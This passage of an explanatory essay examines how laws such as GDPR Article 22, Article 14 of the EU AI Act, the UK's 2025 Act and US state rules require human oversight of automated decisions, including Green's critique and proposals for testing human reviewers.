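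A court in Wiesbaden saw a gap in the law if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the credit score, and the lender couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), which ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they don't know about it.

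This makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having a person act on the machine's output, but someone now has to establish how much weight that person gives the score. Frequent agreement with the score isn't enough to show this. Comparing applicants on either side of a cut-off would be more informative. If a bank accepts 90% of applicants one point above the cut-off and 15% of those one point below, the score effectively determines the outcome, since the two groups hardly differ in anything else. A bank could run this test on its own records, but Article 22 doesn't require it to.

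### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for systems that it classifies as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who is entitled to benefits. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* gives the purpose of human oversight as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it rests mainly on the argument from machine failures. Developers must supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to

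- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions,
- remain aware of automation bias,
- interpret its output correctly,
- disregard or reverse that output in any particular case,
- stop the system safely.

Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

The AI Act is one of the few laws that mention a specific psychological bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the awareness duty is hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on developers neglects design and working conditions as causes of the bias. The supplier to the hypothetical benefits agency, for example, can put a warning in the manual, but the agency gives each official 50 files a day. McClune (2026) complains in an opinion piece, *AI’s human in the loop means you*, that nobody says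 how to meet the oversight requirement or enforce it. That goes a little too far, because the five abilities are fairly specific, but they give an inspector no limit on how many errors an overseer may miss.

The Act sets stricter rules for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each of them would wrongly confirm 30% of false matches and wrongly reject 10% of true ones. If their mistakes are independent, both would confirm only 9% of false matches, but at least one would reject 19% of true ones. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do great harm, if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

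Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring or benefits. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The change entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review.

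Systems already in use before these dates are exempt from the requirements unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If the benefits agency keeps its present system largely unchanged, Article 14 may therefore not protect its claimants until then. The same amendment weakened a duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to help staff learn about it.

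The Act also has a narrower scope than the GDPR. Its preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, so Article 14 would probably not cover a formula like Robodebt's income averaging. Article 22 of the GDPR covers automated decisions of any kind.

### Britain and the United States

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally permits fully automated decisions, with tighter limits if they use sensitive data such as health records. When a fully automated decision is significant, the organisation must tell the people affected and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. These safeguards apply whenever there is "no meaningful human involvement", so an organisation cannot avoid them just by having someone sign off the decision. To judge whether involvement is meaningful, it must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling,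 the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics.

The British data regulator had already taken a similar view of the older law. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) quotes the regulator's 2020 guidance that a decision doesn't escape Article 22 "just because a human has 'rubber-stamped' it".

American states have rules for particular kinds of decision. A 2020 Washington State law requires "meaningful human review" when public agencies use facial recognition for decisions with serious consequences. The reviewers must have training and the authority to change the decision. Since January 2025, health insurers in California may not let software refuse, delay or change treatment on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical question must make that decision.

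California's privacy regulations on automated decisions took effect in January 2026, though businesses already using such systems have until January 2027 to comply. A decision is exempt if a person is sufficiently involved in it, but the standard for that involvement is fairly demanding. The person must know how to interpret the system's output, review it together with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision.

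Lawmakers don't always state why they want a person involved, so the second column below is partly an inference from what the person has to do.

| Law | Main reason for the person | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Dignity and the chance to contest a decision | None about the person's accuracy |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Catching machine failures | The design must allow effective oversight, but the article sets no measure of errors caught |
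| UK Act of 2025 | The chance to contest a decision | That involvement is meaningful, but not that it improves decisions |
| Washington, facial recognition | Catching false matches | Tests of the software in operating conditions |
| California, health insurance | Professional judgement and accountability | Periodic review of the software's performance |
| California, privacy regulations | Independent judgement | That the person can and does review the output, but not how accurately |

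### How a nominal reviewer changes the legal position

Suppose the benefits agency has an official click "approve" on each of the machine's 10,000 decisions. At five seconds a click, this would take about 14 hours a year. Read literally, Article 22 would no longer apply, because the decisions would no longer be "solely" automated. Claimants would then lose the right to human intervention that may come with a fully automated decision, so a reviewer who approves decisions without examining them can leave claimants with less legal protection than if there were no reviewer.

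European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this with guidance, which Green quotes, requiring oversight that is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The Court of Justice's ruling on SCHUFA also helps where the official relies heavily on a score. But someone has to find out how the official handles each case, and the organisation has little reason to disclose it.

Some guidance treats very frequent agreement with the machine as a warning sign. Making this a rule would be harmful, because the right amount of agreement depends on how good the machine is. Suppose an inspector expected the agency's officials to override 10% of the machine's 10,000 recommendations, of which 500 are wrong. Even if the officials corrected all 500 errors, they would also have to override 500 correct recommendations, and would end up with as many errors as the machine alone.

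Outsiders may be able to learn little from a Dutch city's public register of algorithms. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines the register's entry for Avola, a program that applies the written rules on welfare benefits. According to the register, Avola makes no decisions automatically, and a caseworker has the final say. If that is true in practice, Article 22's restriction would not apply.

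The register doesn't describe the conditions in which caseworkers decide. A legal adviser from a civil society group suggested that they might be short of time and have to justify any departure from Avola to quality assurance staff. Agreeing with Avola would then take less work than disagreeing. The register also records that the city assessed Avola's effect on fundamental rights, but it doesn't include the results. When de Troya and colleagues obtained the assessment, they found that the city did not track error metrics. When asked about these metrics, the city had said only that errors happen but are too marginal to quantify.

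None of this proves that the caseworkers rubber-stamp Avola's recommendations. The study had eight participants, none of them caseworkers or claimants, and its account of an official missing an error caused by outdated records is hypothetical. But without figures on errors and overrides, neither a claimant nor the city can tell whether the caseworkers really have the final say.

Human review can also exempt organisations from other rules. The AI Act's duty to label AI-generated text apparently covers only text that no human has reviewed or edited, according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity is to just delay most of it*. An employee's quick read could be enough to avoid the label, depending on how strictly regulators define a review.

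### Green's survey of 41 policies

Ben Green, who also ran the risk-score experiments with Chen, collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. They are 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance and ten documents about risk scores used in American criminal justice and child welfare. Green sorted them by the principle each emphasises.

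Twenty policies restrict or attach conditions to "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does, and 12 of these give people an explicit right to human intervention after such a decision. Another 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input. None defines this precisely, but together they suggest that the person must be able to understand how the algorithm works, disagree with it and weigh all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm.

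Green first objects that people often miss errors and override correct advice, so they mostly can't do what these policies expect. Green also objects that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable, arguing that an agency that doesn't trust an algorithm to decide alone should improve it or stop using it. Appointing a reviewer lets the agency answer its critics without doing either.

Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges could consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court was worried about errors and bias, so it required a list of known concerns to accompany the score and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction in letting judges consider a score that isn't allowed to change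 any sentence, because it can improve sentencing only by changing some. The ruling is slightly less restrictive than that, since a score can be one of several factors that together change a sentence, but it gives judges no way to tell how much weight is too much.

The reviewer can also take the blame in place of the people who chose the system. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detectives could have investigated more carefully, but they had not decided to buy the software.

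A duty of review still has some value even if reviewers miss many errors, because it gives someone the authority to act. Under Michigan's MIDAS system, claimants could face a fraud finding that no official had considered. If the law had required an official to approve each finding, a claimant with proof of her wages could have sent it to that official, and her lawyer could have asked what the official had looked at. Staff could also have refused to approve findings they thought were wrong.

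This defence works only if the official has time to read the file and can refuse without being punished. Otherwise the duty makes the official a scapegoat, as Green fears. Green wants agencies to show that human oversight works before they rely on it, but doesn't propose abolishing it.

### Evidence before use

Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all. Some uses would be banned outright. Whether other uses were allowed would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

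| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | People decide, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit | Only people decide |

If the agency wants people and the algorithm to work together, it would also have to show that people can oversee the algorithm and that it improves their decisions. It could begin with quick, cheap laboratory experiments on lay people, then repeat them with its own staff. After introducing the system, it would keep monitoring how staff respond, such as whether they override the algorithm more often for one racial group than another. None of the policies in Green's survey required such tests before use.

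The agency would then publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has similarly barred city departments since 2018 from using surveillance technology without the city council's approval.

A weakness of the proposal is that officials working without a machine don't have to pass any test. In the earlier example, the benefits agency's officials got 8% of claims wrong alone and 6% with the machine's advice. Spending a year gathering evidence and waiting for approval would therefore lead to 200 extra wrong decisions. The delay may be justified to prevent another failure like Robodebt, but the harm from waiting grows as machines improve. A small trial with close monitoring would reduce that harm.

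Green's requirement that the algorithm improve human decisions is also only a test of augmentation, so an approval procedure should require a report of the algorithm's own error rate as well.

### Regulating the whole system

Crootof and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They argue that lawmakers who want both people and machines involved in a decision should regulate the combined system, including its technology, the people who operate it and the organisation around them. Their models are the regulation of railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. They agree on this even though they disagree about how far to trust algorithms and take no common position on whether a person or a machine should make a given decision.

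In the United States, federal design rules for train control systems require the equipment to give operators active tasks and feedback on what the automation is doing, and to warn them before they need to act. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses individual reactor operators, who must pass a test that normally includes a simulator. It also sets minimum crew sizes and limits working hours. For medical devices whose misuse could cause serious harm, the Food and Drug Administration recommends that manufacturers test the final design on at least 15 people from each group of intended users.

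A regulator could adapt all three approaches for the benefits agency. It could require software that shows officials the claimant's original documents, limit the number of files they review per day, and make the agency test a sample of officials on claims with known errors before it buys the system. The agency would have to pass this test again after a major update. Rules like these address causes of poor review that a warning about automation bias does not, and they put the duty on the people who control those causes.

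The comparison has limits. A train operator's mistake is usually easy to recognise afterwards, but two competent officials may disagree about whether a claimant intended to deceive. Tests with known answers would therefore cover clear cases better than contested ones. Few agencies could afford anything like nuclear regulation for every form they process. A test with fifteen officials is large enough to reveal a confusing screen, but too small to measure a false-override rate of 2% or 3% unless each official decides several hundred claims.

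Crootof and colleagues used the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of what to avoid. The final Act improves on the draft by giving duties to the organisation using the system as well as to the developer. To fully regulate the combination of software and human overseers, it would also have to make the organisation and the developer test the two together.
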